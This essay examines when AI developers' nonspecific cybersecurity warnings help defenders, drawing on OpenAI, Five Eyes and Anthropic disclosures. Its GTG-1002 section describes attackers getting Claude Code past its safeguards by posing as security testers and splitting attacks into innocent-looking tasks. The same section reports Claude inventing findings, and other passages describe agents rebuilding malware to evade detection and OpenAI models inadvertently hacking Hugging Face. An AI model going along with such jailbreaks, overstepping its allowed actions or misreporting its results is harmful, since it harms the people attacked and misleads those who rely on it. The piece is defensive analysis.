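# When Nonspecific Risk Warnings from AI Developers Help and When They Only Add Noise

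## What makes a warning nonspecific

A nonspecific warning is a statement about a danger that omits the details recipients would need to identify the threat and, often, to choose a response. Developers of advanced AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have issued a number of these warnings since 2025, mostly about hacking and, in December 2026, about encryption. The recipients include hospital security teams, government officials, rival developers and ordinary news readers. Whether the warnings help any of them much is disputed.

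Security teams are used to more specific warnings. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation announced a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in much Java software. Attackers could run their own code on a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text, and Apache told users to upgrade to version 2.15.0. An administrator could read that notice, search the servers for Log4j and start work the same afternoon. The same administrator could have learned from the headline of Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) that some threat was getting worse, but not which software to look for.

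A full warning would cover what the threat is, whom it affects, when it will arrive, how likely it is, and what to do about it. Apache covered nearly all of this. It described the flaw, named the fix, and listed the affected versions, which indirectly identified the people affected. The danger was already present, and Apache rated it critical but gave no probability that any given server would be attacked. The headline about OpenAI's models gave a loose date (the arrival of new models) and the word "high", which could be mistaken for a likelihood.

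If a warning identifies whom a threat affects, everyone else can stop reading. A date lets a team decide whether to schedule the work this week or budget for it next year. A likelihood helps them decide whether a precaution is worth taking. A vague warning can fail to help with that decision even when it is true, because recipients who already believed it have no reason to change their estimate. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) remarked that OpenAI's news "should come as a surprise to exactly no one."

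### Detail about the threat and detail about the response

An issuer can describe only the threat or recommend only a response. The National Security Agency (NSA), which sets security rules for the most sensitive US government networks, did the latter in December 2026. AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, and US officials would not say which algorithms were involved. The NSA still gave the owners of those networks a list of tasks, summarized in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026): inventory public-key algorithms, sort out the equipment that nobody can patch, and move to version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections.

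Anthropic had done roughly the opposite that July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The findings were detailed, but security teams had nothing to fix because neither result affected any system in use.

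| | Response named | No response for most recipients |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat detailed** | Apache's Log4j notice: a described flaw in listed versions, and an upgrade | Anthropic's July 2026 attacks on HAWK and shortened AES: published findings, no working system at risk |
| **Threat hidden** | The NSA's December 2026 guidance: unnamed weaknesses, and a list of jobs to start | "High" cybersecurity risk from coming OpenAI models, as the headlines had it |

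A warning that names a protective step but hides the threat works when that step covers every version of the threat the recipient might face. For example, computers use public-key algorithms to agree on secret keys and to check each other's identity. An organization that replaces its old public-key algorithms with post-quantum ones, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, is better off whichever of the old ones turns out to be weak. It also gains protection against quantum computers, the original reason for the change. But anyone who reads an instruction to replace public-key algorithms, including an attacker, can guess roughly where the trouble lies.

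### Four kinds of developer warning

AI developers issue at least four kinds of warning, and the reason for the missing detail differs from one to the next.

A forecast about future models, such as the one OpenAI published in December 2025, concerns attacks that nobody has carried out yet, so there is no flaw or victim to name.

A report of misuse trends describes what people have already done with a model. Examples are Anthropic's November 2025 account of spies using its Claude model to break into organizations and an earlier Anthropic warning about AI-enabled cybercrime, which The Decoder covered in *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In these cases the developer can examine the accounts and prompts involved, so it has specific details and decides how many to publish.

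A warning can also be nonspecific because the developer withholds details of what it found. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but withheld the methods.

The last kind is a general call to prepare. In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter telling organizations that they had a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" against AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter addressed hospitals, water plants and everyone else at once, so it could hardly give advice specific to any one of them.

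The reason a warning lacks detail affects what critics can reasonably demand. They can press a company that is withholding details to release more of them, or to share them with more people. It would be pointless to press a company that is only forecasting to name a specific flaw, but critics can fairly ask it for a date, a probability and a clear statement of what it expects its models to be able to do.

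### Capability thresholds

OpenAI did supply the last of those, but most of it didn't reach the public. The company's post, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), concerns "High" *capability*. High is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that triggers extra safeguards. For cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as High if it can write working zero-day exploits, which use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about, to break into well-protected systems from outside. A model also counts as High if it can give attackers substantial help with complicated, hard-to-detect intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

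OpenAI wrote that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach a "high" level of cybersecurity capability. This is an assumption about what models can do, but the headlines collected in the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* show that many outlets, including Reuters, reported it as a warning of "high" risk. Risk also depends on who can use the model's abilities and how well the targets have prepared.

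Thresholds were designed to govern what developers do, and they make rather poor public alerts. For a developer's own staff, a model crossing a threshold is a specific event with a set response. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the level above High, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A hospital that hears the same news learns something about the model but not what to do about it.

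### Indicators of compromise

Indicators of compromise are far more detailed. They are traces of an attack that defenders can search for, typically the address of a server the attackers used or a file hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In October 2026 the NSA joined the FBI and others in publishing an advisory about hackers linked to the Chinese government. The keywords attached to the NSA's announcement include two file names, DC.exe and Curlc4.txt, and a security team can search its machines for names like these with ordinary tools.

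An intruder can rename a file or switch servers, so indicators of compromise become outdated, and finding none is weak evidence that no intrusion occurred. Indicators also exist only after an attack has taken place. A company reporting misuse may well have some to share, but one forecasting what next year's models could do has none, even if it wants to be open.

### Public and private channels

When details exist, a developer can choose who receives them. A public channel, such as a blog post or press statement, reaches everyone, including attackers, while a private channel reaches recipients the developer has picked, such as a government agency, the maker of a vulnerable product or a vetted customer. Anthropic and OpenAI used both for their cryptographic findings. They first reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, then told the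 public later in much less detail.

Some private channels are ongoing. In its December 2025 post, OpenAI announced plans for a program that would give people working on cyberdefense stronger capabilities than other customers get. It also described working with rival labs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-backed nonprofit, to develop a shared understanding of how attackers might use AI.

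A warning that looks empty in public may therefore have a much more detailed private version, and anyone judging the public version needs to know who received the private one. That can be hard to find out. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a post on the encryption findings, Soghoian (2026) wrote that the people who know the details are, as far as Soghoian understands, sworn to secrecy. Soghoian wrote that everyone else, including policymakers and much of the security community, has to work from "analysis and breadcrumbs."

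### One warning, three recipients

A warning is actionable for a recipient if it gives them a step that is worth taking now and that they would not otherwise have taken now. The same warning can be actionable for one reader but not another. On December 2, 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

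Deans (2026) writes in *Eight tech firms back faster quantum-safe encryption. Where should healthcare start?* that a hospital security team must decide which connections to upgrade first. An adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, so connections that carry long-lived secrets, such as genomic data, should take priority. Deans advises following the data from sender to recipient, because an imaging portal may have a modern connection at its public gateway and an older one between the gateway and the archive. The team can start without knowing which algorithm is weak, but it will struggle to finish because the agencies named no affected products and the technology companies backing the call gave no schedule for individual products.

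It is harder to judge how much of that work the warning caused. Two months earlier, *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026), from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), had already described planning for post-quantum cryptography as work that needs a long lead time. It put more weight on generic actions, which are precautions that reduce harm from many threats and that a hospital can take without knowing which one is coming: multi-factor authentication, an inventory of equipment, timely patching and a plan for incidents. A hospital that had followed this advice already had much of its list when the December warning came. The warning gave that hospital a reason to hurry and gave hospitals that had done nothing a reason to start.

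A minister can set deadlines, budgets and purchasing rules without knowing which algorithm a warning concerns. Otto notes that an executive order earlier in 2026, before the warning, had moved the federal deadline for the US post-quantum transition from 2035 to 2030. But "no immediate threat" and "upgrade quickly" give too little sense of likelihood and timing for a minister to decide how much money to take from other things. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, addressed this by urging organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommending a measured approach for most others. A minister can also ask an agency such as Horne's for a private briefing, which a hospital usually cannot.

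*What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, advises the public mainly to keep software up to date, along with basics such as using unique passwords and two-factor authentication. This advice is sound, but it would have been just as sound before the news. Some readers will have installed an update they had been putting off, so the warning was slightly actionable for them. Extra detail helps only recipients who can do something different because of it. Software makers and online services have to replace the weak algorithm, so naming it would not have given the public anything more to do.

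### Three views of nonspecific warnings

Supporters of nonspecific warnings think they give recipients time to start slow work, such as replacing encryption, before anyone can safely publish the details. Skeptics think a warning is noise until its recipients can act on it, and that every such warning reduces the attention and trust people may give to later ones. Others think the warnings mainly serve the companies issuing them, by advertising the power of their models to customers, governments and investors at a time when, as Axios reported, both OpenAI and Anthropic were aiming for stock-market listings.

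## The case for warning before details can be given

People who favor early warnings argue that some defenses take so long to build that defenders have to start before anyone can tell them exactly what is coming. Most of the public case rests on three statements issued between December 2025 and August 2026.

### What the three statements asked for

OpenAI issued the first warning on December 10, 2025, based mainly on two scores from capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants attack deliberately vulnerable software to find hidden text. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% in November. It planned around the High threshold because it expected the trend to continue. The score could rise only 24 more points, so it was a poor guide to how much more capable the next models would be.

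Axios pointed out that OpenAI didn't say when it expected the first High model or what type of model it would be. But OpenAI's Fouad Matin told Axios that the forecast was based on models' new ability to work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks practical. He added that "in any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily." That remark was probably more useful to a security team than the forecast, because it suggested that ordinary monitoring would catch the attacks OpenAI had in mind.

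OpenAI asked almost nothing of outsiders. Most of its post describes its own safeguards and programs, and the only immediate step it offered was applying for Aardvark, a tool that scans code for flaws and proposes fixes. Advice had to come from others, such as Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that he said the warning was a reason to get basic protections right.

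The second statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, came from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They published it on June 22, 2026, and said they expected AI to transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They addressed executives rather than technicians, cited no test results or incidents, and conceded that the practical steps they recommended "are not new, but are now urgent."

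Two days later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) published a longer list of measures for Canadian organizations, including central logging and separating key systems so that an intruder cannot move between them. It was also slightly more specific about the danger, saying that AI was in some cases cutting the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours.

OpenAI led the third effort, the open letter published on August 27, 2026, as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Over 150 organizations had signed it within a week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft and many security vendors among them, but also Visa, Mastercard and Citigroup, which have large networks of their own to defend. The signatories predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and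 sophisticated "in the coming months."

Their requests to ordinary organizations overlap heavily with those of the Five Eyes agencies.

| Subject | Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | Open letter, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Give security leaders authority and resources | Treat defense like an incident that outranks everything except critical business operations |
| Known flaws | Patch faster | Fix the highest-risk weaknesses and check that the fixes work |
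| Old systems | Deal with unsupported systems | Upgrade or replace them; add other protections where patching would disrupt essential services |
| Access | Limit who can reach critical systems; require strong authentication | Give each user and program only the access it needs |
| Exposure | Disconnect or isolate systems that need not be reachable | No separate request |
| Incidents | Test response plans and assume breaches will happen | No separate request |
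| AI | Use AI tools in defense | Use cheaper models for broad coverage and the strongest ones for the hardest problems; hold AI-generated code to a higher standard |

Most of this was standing advice. Patching, access control and replacing old systems were on security teams' lists long before 2025, and the US health department gives hospitals similar instructions. For ordinary organizations, the letter mainly added the use of AI models and checks on AI-generated code. Its demand that they treat the work as urgently as a security incident would also be a large change if taken literally. A hospital would have to suspend most of its other computer projects, and the signatories gave no date for resuming them.

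The signatories' requests to governments and AI developers were more original. They asked governments to fund defense at essential services that lack staff or money, and to speed up the programs that give vetted defenders access to stronger models. They asked AI developers to make it possible to trace what AI agents do and who is accountable for them, and to share "credible threat assessments" with governments, security partners and the maintainers of open-source software. But Axios noted that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments.

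### Slow defenses need lead time

The best argument for these warnings is that attackers exploit flaws faster than operators can fix them. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures industrial and other connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that repair in critical infrastructure is "glacial." An operator has to negotiate a maintenance window and coordinate many devices, and a machine that fails to restart can cost a fortune. The security company CrowdStrike found that in the first half of 2026, attackers adopted 88% of newly public proof-of-concept exploits (working demonstrations of how to use a flaw) within 48 hours. An operator who waits for a published exploit before planning repairs may have two days to do several months' work.

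Organizations need time to prepare for fast repairs. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian agencies' networks, ordered those agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. The previous window was 14 days, according to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*. Yet CISA gave agencies 180 days to adopt the new timetable, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. They needed to learn how to sort flaws by urgency and check whether an intruder had already got in, and no agency could set all that up in the three days after a flaw appeared.

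Lead time helps only with work that doesn't depend on the missing details. An operator can't patch a flaw without knowing what it is, but can take a controller off the internet, schedule maintenance windows or rehearse a recovery. That work requires skilled staff, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that many infrastructure operators lack workers who understand how to protect physical systems from digital threats. A few months' notice doesn't help much if the operator can't hire anyone in that time.

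Months of warning is enough time for a company to improve how it patches office computers, but not for a plant whose equipment takes years to replace. The plant needed a warning years earlier, when the people issuing it would have known even less. So the organizations that most need early warning will have to act on the vaguest information.

This argument calls for a warning that reaches many people, but not necessarily the public. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center already provides threat intelligence to thousands of US public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The center could pass on a developer's forecast with advice suited to each group. But a message to thousands of recipients would probably leak, so it would have to leave out anything unsafe to publish. When a fix depends on a few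 software or equipment makers, a private warning with full details is better, since those makers can repair the flaw for all their customers.

### Warnings as leverage inside an organization

Security staff often know what they should fix but cannot get the money. A public warning gives them something to show the board.

The best evidence for this concerns Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 with a warning about its hacking abilities, and Project Glasswing, a related program for selected defenders. In CSO Online's *AI may finally unlock the cyber budgets CISOs have wanted for years* (2026), Nate Rollings, security chief at Zafran Security, credited the two with "buy-in from the top down" for bigger security budgets. Zafran sells security software, so Rollings had an interest in bigger budgets. But Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, and its securities regulator,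 ASIC, heard something similar at nine roundtables in June and July 2026 with more than 380 organizations, mostly financial firms. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that participants said boards had become more engaged, and that for many participants Anthropic's post about Mythos was a "crystallising moment."

Boards can evidently respond to a developer's warning without knowing which of their systems are weak. It may matter that Mythos already existed, whereas OpenAI's December forecast was about future models.

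Spending the money well takes more detail. Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026) reported that by August 2026 many security leaders had larger budgets but couldn't decide how to use them. They were debating whether to buy attack simulations, tools for finding flaws, penetration tests (attempted break-ins by hired specialists) or bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws). A warning that AI will make attacks worse gives them a reason to buy any of these but doesn't help them choose. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, advised security leaders to put more into fundamentals such as threat detection and incident response.

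Some executives will also want a better reason than AI to spend more. Ian Thornton-Trump, security chief at Inversion6, told CSO Online that an executive would laugh at a request to "spend a ton of money on AI for cyber." He recommended asking for more money with a plan that also covers getting less than the full amount.

In principle, a public warning should also help customers negotiate better contracts. The open letter urged organizations to raise the security standard of what they buy. Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco all signed it, so their customers can now cite it when negotiating with them. There is room for better terms, since APRA found that contracts with AI suppliers often lacked protections covering audits, model changes and incident reporting, according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*. But there is no reported case of a customer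 winning better terms by citing the letter or either of the other statements.

Security chiefs need a public document to put pressure on a supplier, because they can't show the supplier a confidential briefing. That document can come from a regulator instead of an AI developer. When ASIC wrote to Australian financial firms in May 2026, it required them to put the letter before their boards, which OpenAI can't require of anyone.

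### Details that help attackers

The usual defense of leaving details out is that attackers read warnings too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this worry more generally in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific data can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and so can a general idea without the data needed to carry it out. Drawing attention to something already known can also be dangerous, since people who had overlooked it may take an interest.

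A warning without details deals with the first of these dangers but may leave the other two. If a developer announces that its model found serious flaws in a certain type of industrial controller, attackers know where to start looking, even though the announcement describes no flaw they can use. The August letter was much less risky because attackers largely knew already that AI could help them.

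Bostrom's account supports keeping some details secret, but it gives no reason to also warn the public, since a developer could avoid the hazard by telling only the people who can fix the problem. The letter's signatories recommended private disclosure. At least one of the agencies behind the June statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, also had a private channel through its participation in Project Glasswing.

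The argument also doesn't explain everything the three statements left out. OpenAI could have published its estimate of the chance that a model would reach High within six months without helping attackers much. The Five Eyes agencies may have had classified reasons for writing "months," but they could still have said how confident they were.

Keeping a method secret is also less useful once attackers are using it. On August 18, 2026, nine days before the open letter, US agencies published an advisory about attackers targeting Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers, which run industrial machinery. According to SiliconANGLE, the agencies said the attackers had disguised AI-generated scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. A water utility could check whether it owned that equipment and look for unfamiliar monitoring tools, while the attackers learned mainly that the agencies had noticed them.

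### A claim to know about the danger

People may also be entitled to a warning they cannot act on. Patients have an interest in knowing that the hospital they depend on faces a growing danger, even though they cannot patch its computers. Their claim to a warning is stronger against a company that is helping to create the danger and profiting from it. A private warning cannot satisfy this claim because it would not reach the patients.

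But if people have a right to know, they have a right to more than these warnings gave them. The US Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires plants to report the hazardous chemicals they hold, so residents can find out what is stored nearby. Readers of the open letter learned that hospitals and water plants in general were at risk, but nothing about their local ones. Publishing a list of the weakest hospitals would satisfy patients' claim to know far better, but it would also show attackers which hospitals to target.

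Developers can be open about their own conduct with much less danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The day before the open letter appeared, OpenAI acknowledged in a separate report that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. The letter doesn't mention the incident. Its signatories attributed the danger to increasingly capable models "around the world," but the public had at least as much right to know what one signatory's models had already done.

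### Whether anyone changed a budget, a deadline or a rule

There is no clear public evidence that any recipient changed a budget, a deadline or a rule because of these three statements. Organizations rarely explain their security budgets in public, so some may have made changes without announcing them. The changes on record have other explanations or came too early to be responses to the statements.

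The three-day deadline in CISA's directive looks like the best candidate, because officials justified it partly by advances in AI. But CISA issued the directive on June 10, 2026, twelve days before the Five Eyes statement. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, backed the directive and then signed the statement, so the agency acted on the danger before it joined in warning others. The directive came six months after OpenAI's forecast, but The Record does not report that the forecast played any part in it.

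The Australian regulators' letters, dated April 30 and May 8, also came before the Five Eyes statement. Elsewhere, financial authorities mostly repeated existing rules. In a joint statement on frontier AI, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote that firms' investment should reflect the emerging threat, but that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, likewise described the advice in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* as complementing its existing expectations.

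A warning could affect what firms must do without a new rule. Corrs Chambers Westgarth points out that one of APRA's standards requires firms to match their security to the size of the threats they face, so it demands more as those threats grow. A bank that has read several official warnings will find it harder to argue that last year's defenses are still enough. However, there is no published example of a regulator using one of the three statements this way.

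Budget figures don't show an effect either. RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group for retail and hospitality companies, surveyed security chiefs and found that security spending rose from 0.57% of revenue to 0.75% during 2025. OpenAI's forecast came three weeks before the year ended, too late to explain the increase. More than half of the respondents expected their budgets to grow again in 2026, but Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* described the growth as gradual. The larger budgets that Axios reported in August followed the alarm over Mythos.

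The clearest change after the open letter came from OpenAI, which had led it. On September 3, a week after the letter, the company committed $1 billion to help defenders of essential services over the following six months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* noted that the letter had urged AI companies to provide this kind of support. The commitment consists of subsidized access to OpenAI's own models, along with training, technical help and partnerships. That could help a water utility with old code and no one to review it a great deal. OpenAI had earlier offered up to $1 million in credits and other help to states and utilities already affected by attacks on US water systems, and it reported that teams used this help to develop and confirm fixes while the water kept running.

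## The case for waiting until recipients can act

Threat-intelligence analysts study attackers so that defenders can find and stop them. Many judge a published report by whether readers can use it to check their own networks. A report that fails this test takes up a security team's time without helping it. These analysts want whoever has details of a danger to share them with people who can use them, and to warn everyone else only when there is something they can do.

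Their complaints came to a head over a report that Anthropic published on November 13, 2025.

### The GTG-1002 report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation the company detected in September of that year. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, although CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by reporting at least 30 breaches.

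The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and built a framework that split each attack into small jobs that looked legitimate by themselves, such as scanning a network or testing a password. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defenses. After a person chose the target, Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and waited for a person to approve the break-in. Once inside, it collected passwords, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes.

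Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. That figure seems to exclude building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and "human intensive." He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

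Anthropic said it published the case to help others strengthen their defenses. By then it had banned the accounts, notified authorities and industry partners, and shared information with affected organizations "where appropriate." But the 13-page report contained no indicators of compromise, so a security team couldn't use it to search its machines for signs of GTG-1002.

### What the critics wanted

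Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, pointed out the missing indicators the next day. He added that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections," and concluded that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Anthropic could have answered the complaint about indicators by publishing them, but the point about existing detections is harder to answer. If existing tools already catch these techniques, a well-run security team had little to gain from any warning about them.

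An offensive security specialist who goes by djnn wrote that a usable report should tell others about a new type of attack and give them the traces they need to find it, according to the technology news site The Stack. Those traces usually include domain names, file hashes and the addresses behind phishing emails. djnn also expected the report to list the attackers' tools, make some recommendations, and describe the attack using ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. The catalog gives each method a code, so security teams can be sure they are discussing the same one.

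djnn complained that Anthropic hadn't explained who was at risk, what the attackers took, or how a response team could spot an AI agent in its network. The first two complaints were a little unfair, since Anthropic named the sectors and described some of the stolen data, such as password hashes and system configurations. The third was fair. Anthropic reported that the agents worked at several operations per second, too fast for a person, but it apparently measured this on its own service. It didn't describe what the same activity would look like to a victim.

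The critics wanted the kind of detail that companies had published before. The Stack noted that a month earlier, the security company Volexity had released indicators for a group it believed was using language models, and OpenAI had matched attackers' behavior to ATT&CK in its own report.

Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, where it had failed and how often people had to step in. Those details would help a team plan its defenses, even though the team couldn't search for them. Some of what she asked for would also help attackers. She asked for prompts, for example, and a prompt that got past Claude's safeguards once might work again.

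Without indicators, outsiders also couldn't check whether Anthropic's account was right. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, wrote in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure* that analysts would normally look for statements from victims, government confirmation and validation by independent researchers. None of these was available the day after publication. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can," according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of seeking favorable regulation.

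Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology companies, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to share them with the general public. CyberScoop doesn't report his reason. A company might withhold server addresses so that attackers don't learn which servers to abandon, but that reason is weaker here because GTG-1002 already knew from the bans that Anthropic had detected it.

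### What readers could use anyway

Bell thought the technical details were valuable for threat modeling, or working out in advance how someone might attack a system. He advised companies that run their own AI agents to test whether an attacker could misuse those agents in the same way, by giving them a series of innocent-looking tasks. He also advised security teams to check that they would notice automated scanning and systematic password testing. A team can run both checks without knowing which servers GTG-1002 used, so the report was actionable for any team that hadn't already run them.

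Anthropic could also see how the attacker got a model to scan victims' networks, which a victim's own logs don't show even if they record the scan. Forrester's *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* called the release of the information important.

MITRE has since given the campaign its own entry in ATT&CK, listing more than two dozen techniques drawn from Anthropic's report. One is creating a backdoor account to keep access to a system. A security team can watch for such accounts no matter who the attacker is, so Beaumont's claim that the report contained nothing actionable went too far. But someone had to extract the techniques from the report, and a small organization probably would not have done it. The entry also partly supports Beaumont, since most of the techniques are familiar, such as scanning for flaws and logging in with stolen passwords.

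### The study of 832 accounts

In June 2026, Guru, Moix and Klein published a much larger exercise of the same kind, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to ATT&CK, which gave them 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

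The researchers found that 69% of the accounts had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The researchers devised the score by adding up ratings for the attacker, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

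That rise doesn't show that attacks in general became more dangerous. The researchers included only accounts they knew enough about to match to ATT&CK, and they acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores also measure how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

Defenders could take one useful hint from the study, which is to watch more closely for intruders already inside a network. Attempts to list a network's user accounts became 8.9% more common between the two halves of the year, while phishing fell by 8.6%. But these are small changes among people whom one company caught, and they wouldn't justify moving much of a hospital's security budget.

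The study also contains a better defense of the GTG-1002 report than the one Klein gave CyberScoop. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it had used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues concluded that its framework set the group apart, because it let Claude link the stages of an attack and decide what to do next. ATT&CK had no code for that, so the campaign would have looked rather ordinary if Anthropic had published the list of techniques that djnn wanted. This defense doesn't explain why Anthropic left out the server addresses.

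### Indicators that stop working

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is much closer to what the critics had asked for. It covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes indicators for several of the hacking groups.

| What the critics asked for | GTG-1002 report, November 2025 | Misuse report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
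| Servers and domains | None | Listed for several groups |
| Attackers' tools | Types only, such as password crackers | Several malware families and public attack frameworks, by name |
| Who was at risk | Sectors and a rough number of targets | Sectors, regions and rough numbers, group by group |
| Recommendations | Try AI for defense; share threat information | Protect AI access keys like other critical passwords; buy AI access only from authorized sellers |

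There is no evidence that the criticism caused the change. Anthropic (2025) had already used ATT&CK tactics to describe a case in August 2025, three months before the GTG-1002 report. The newer report also covers different attackers, including criminals and a lone activist, whose servers Anthropic may have seen less reason to keep secret.

The recommendation about access keys is an example of a specific, actionable warning. Anthropic found that several groups had stolen keys from its customers and run their attacks at the customers' expense. Any company that uses an AI model through an access key can check where it stores the key and replace it if necessary.

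But the same report gives a reason to expect less from indicators. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006, and links to Russian espionage, used AI agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it evaded detection again, then placed it on disposable servers. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, describes other attackers who had several agents test malware against different security products in June 2026.

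Rebuilt malware no longer matches its old file hash, and domains don't stay useful as indicators much longer than hashes if agents also register new ones, as GTG-20006's agents did. Anthropic wrote that attackers could now, "at least in theory," get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them, but it gave no figures for how long a rebuild took or how long any indicator stayed useful.

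If indicators expire this quickly, the ones Anthropic's critics asked for would have been less useful than the critics thought. Anthropic published the GTG-1002 report about two months after detecting the group, and by then a group like GTG-20006 could have replaced all its malware. Old indicators are still important for discovering break-ins from months ago, because a company that has kept its logs can search them for a known server address.

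Attackers find it harder to change their methods than their files. GTG-20006 mostly got in by abusing a legitimate sign-in process for cloud email, in which a user enters a short code to connect a new device. A company can restrict that process, and the restriction keeps working however often the attackers rebuild their malware. A clear description of the method may now do more to block future attacks than a long list of file hashes.

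Most readers can't use some of the report's findings in any form. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in network equipment in one month. The group also found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic didn't name it, and only its maker could write a fix.

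### Telling only those who can act

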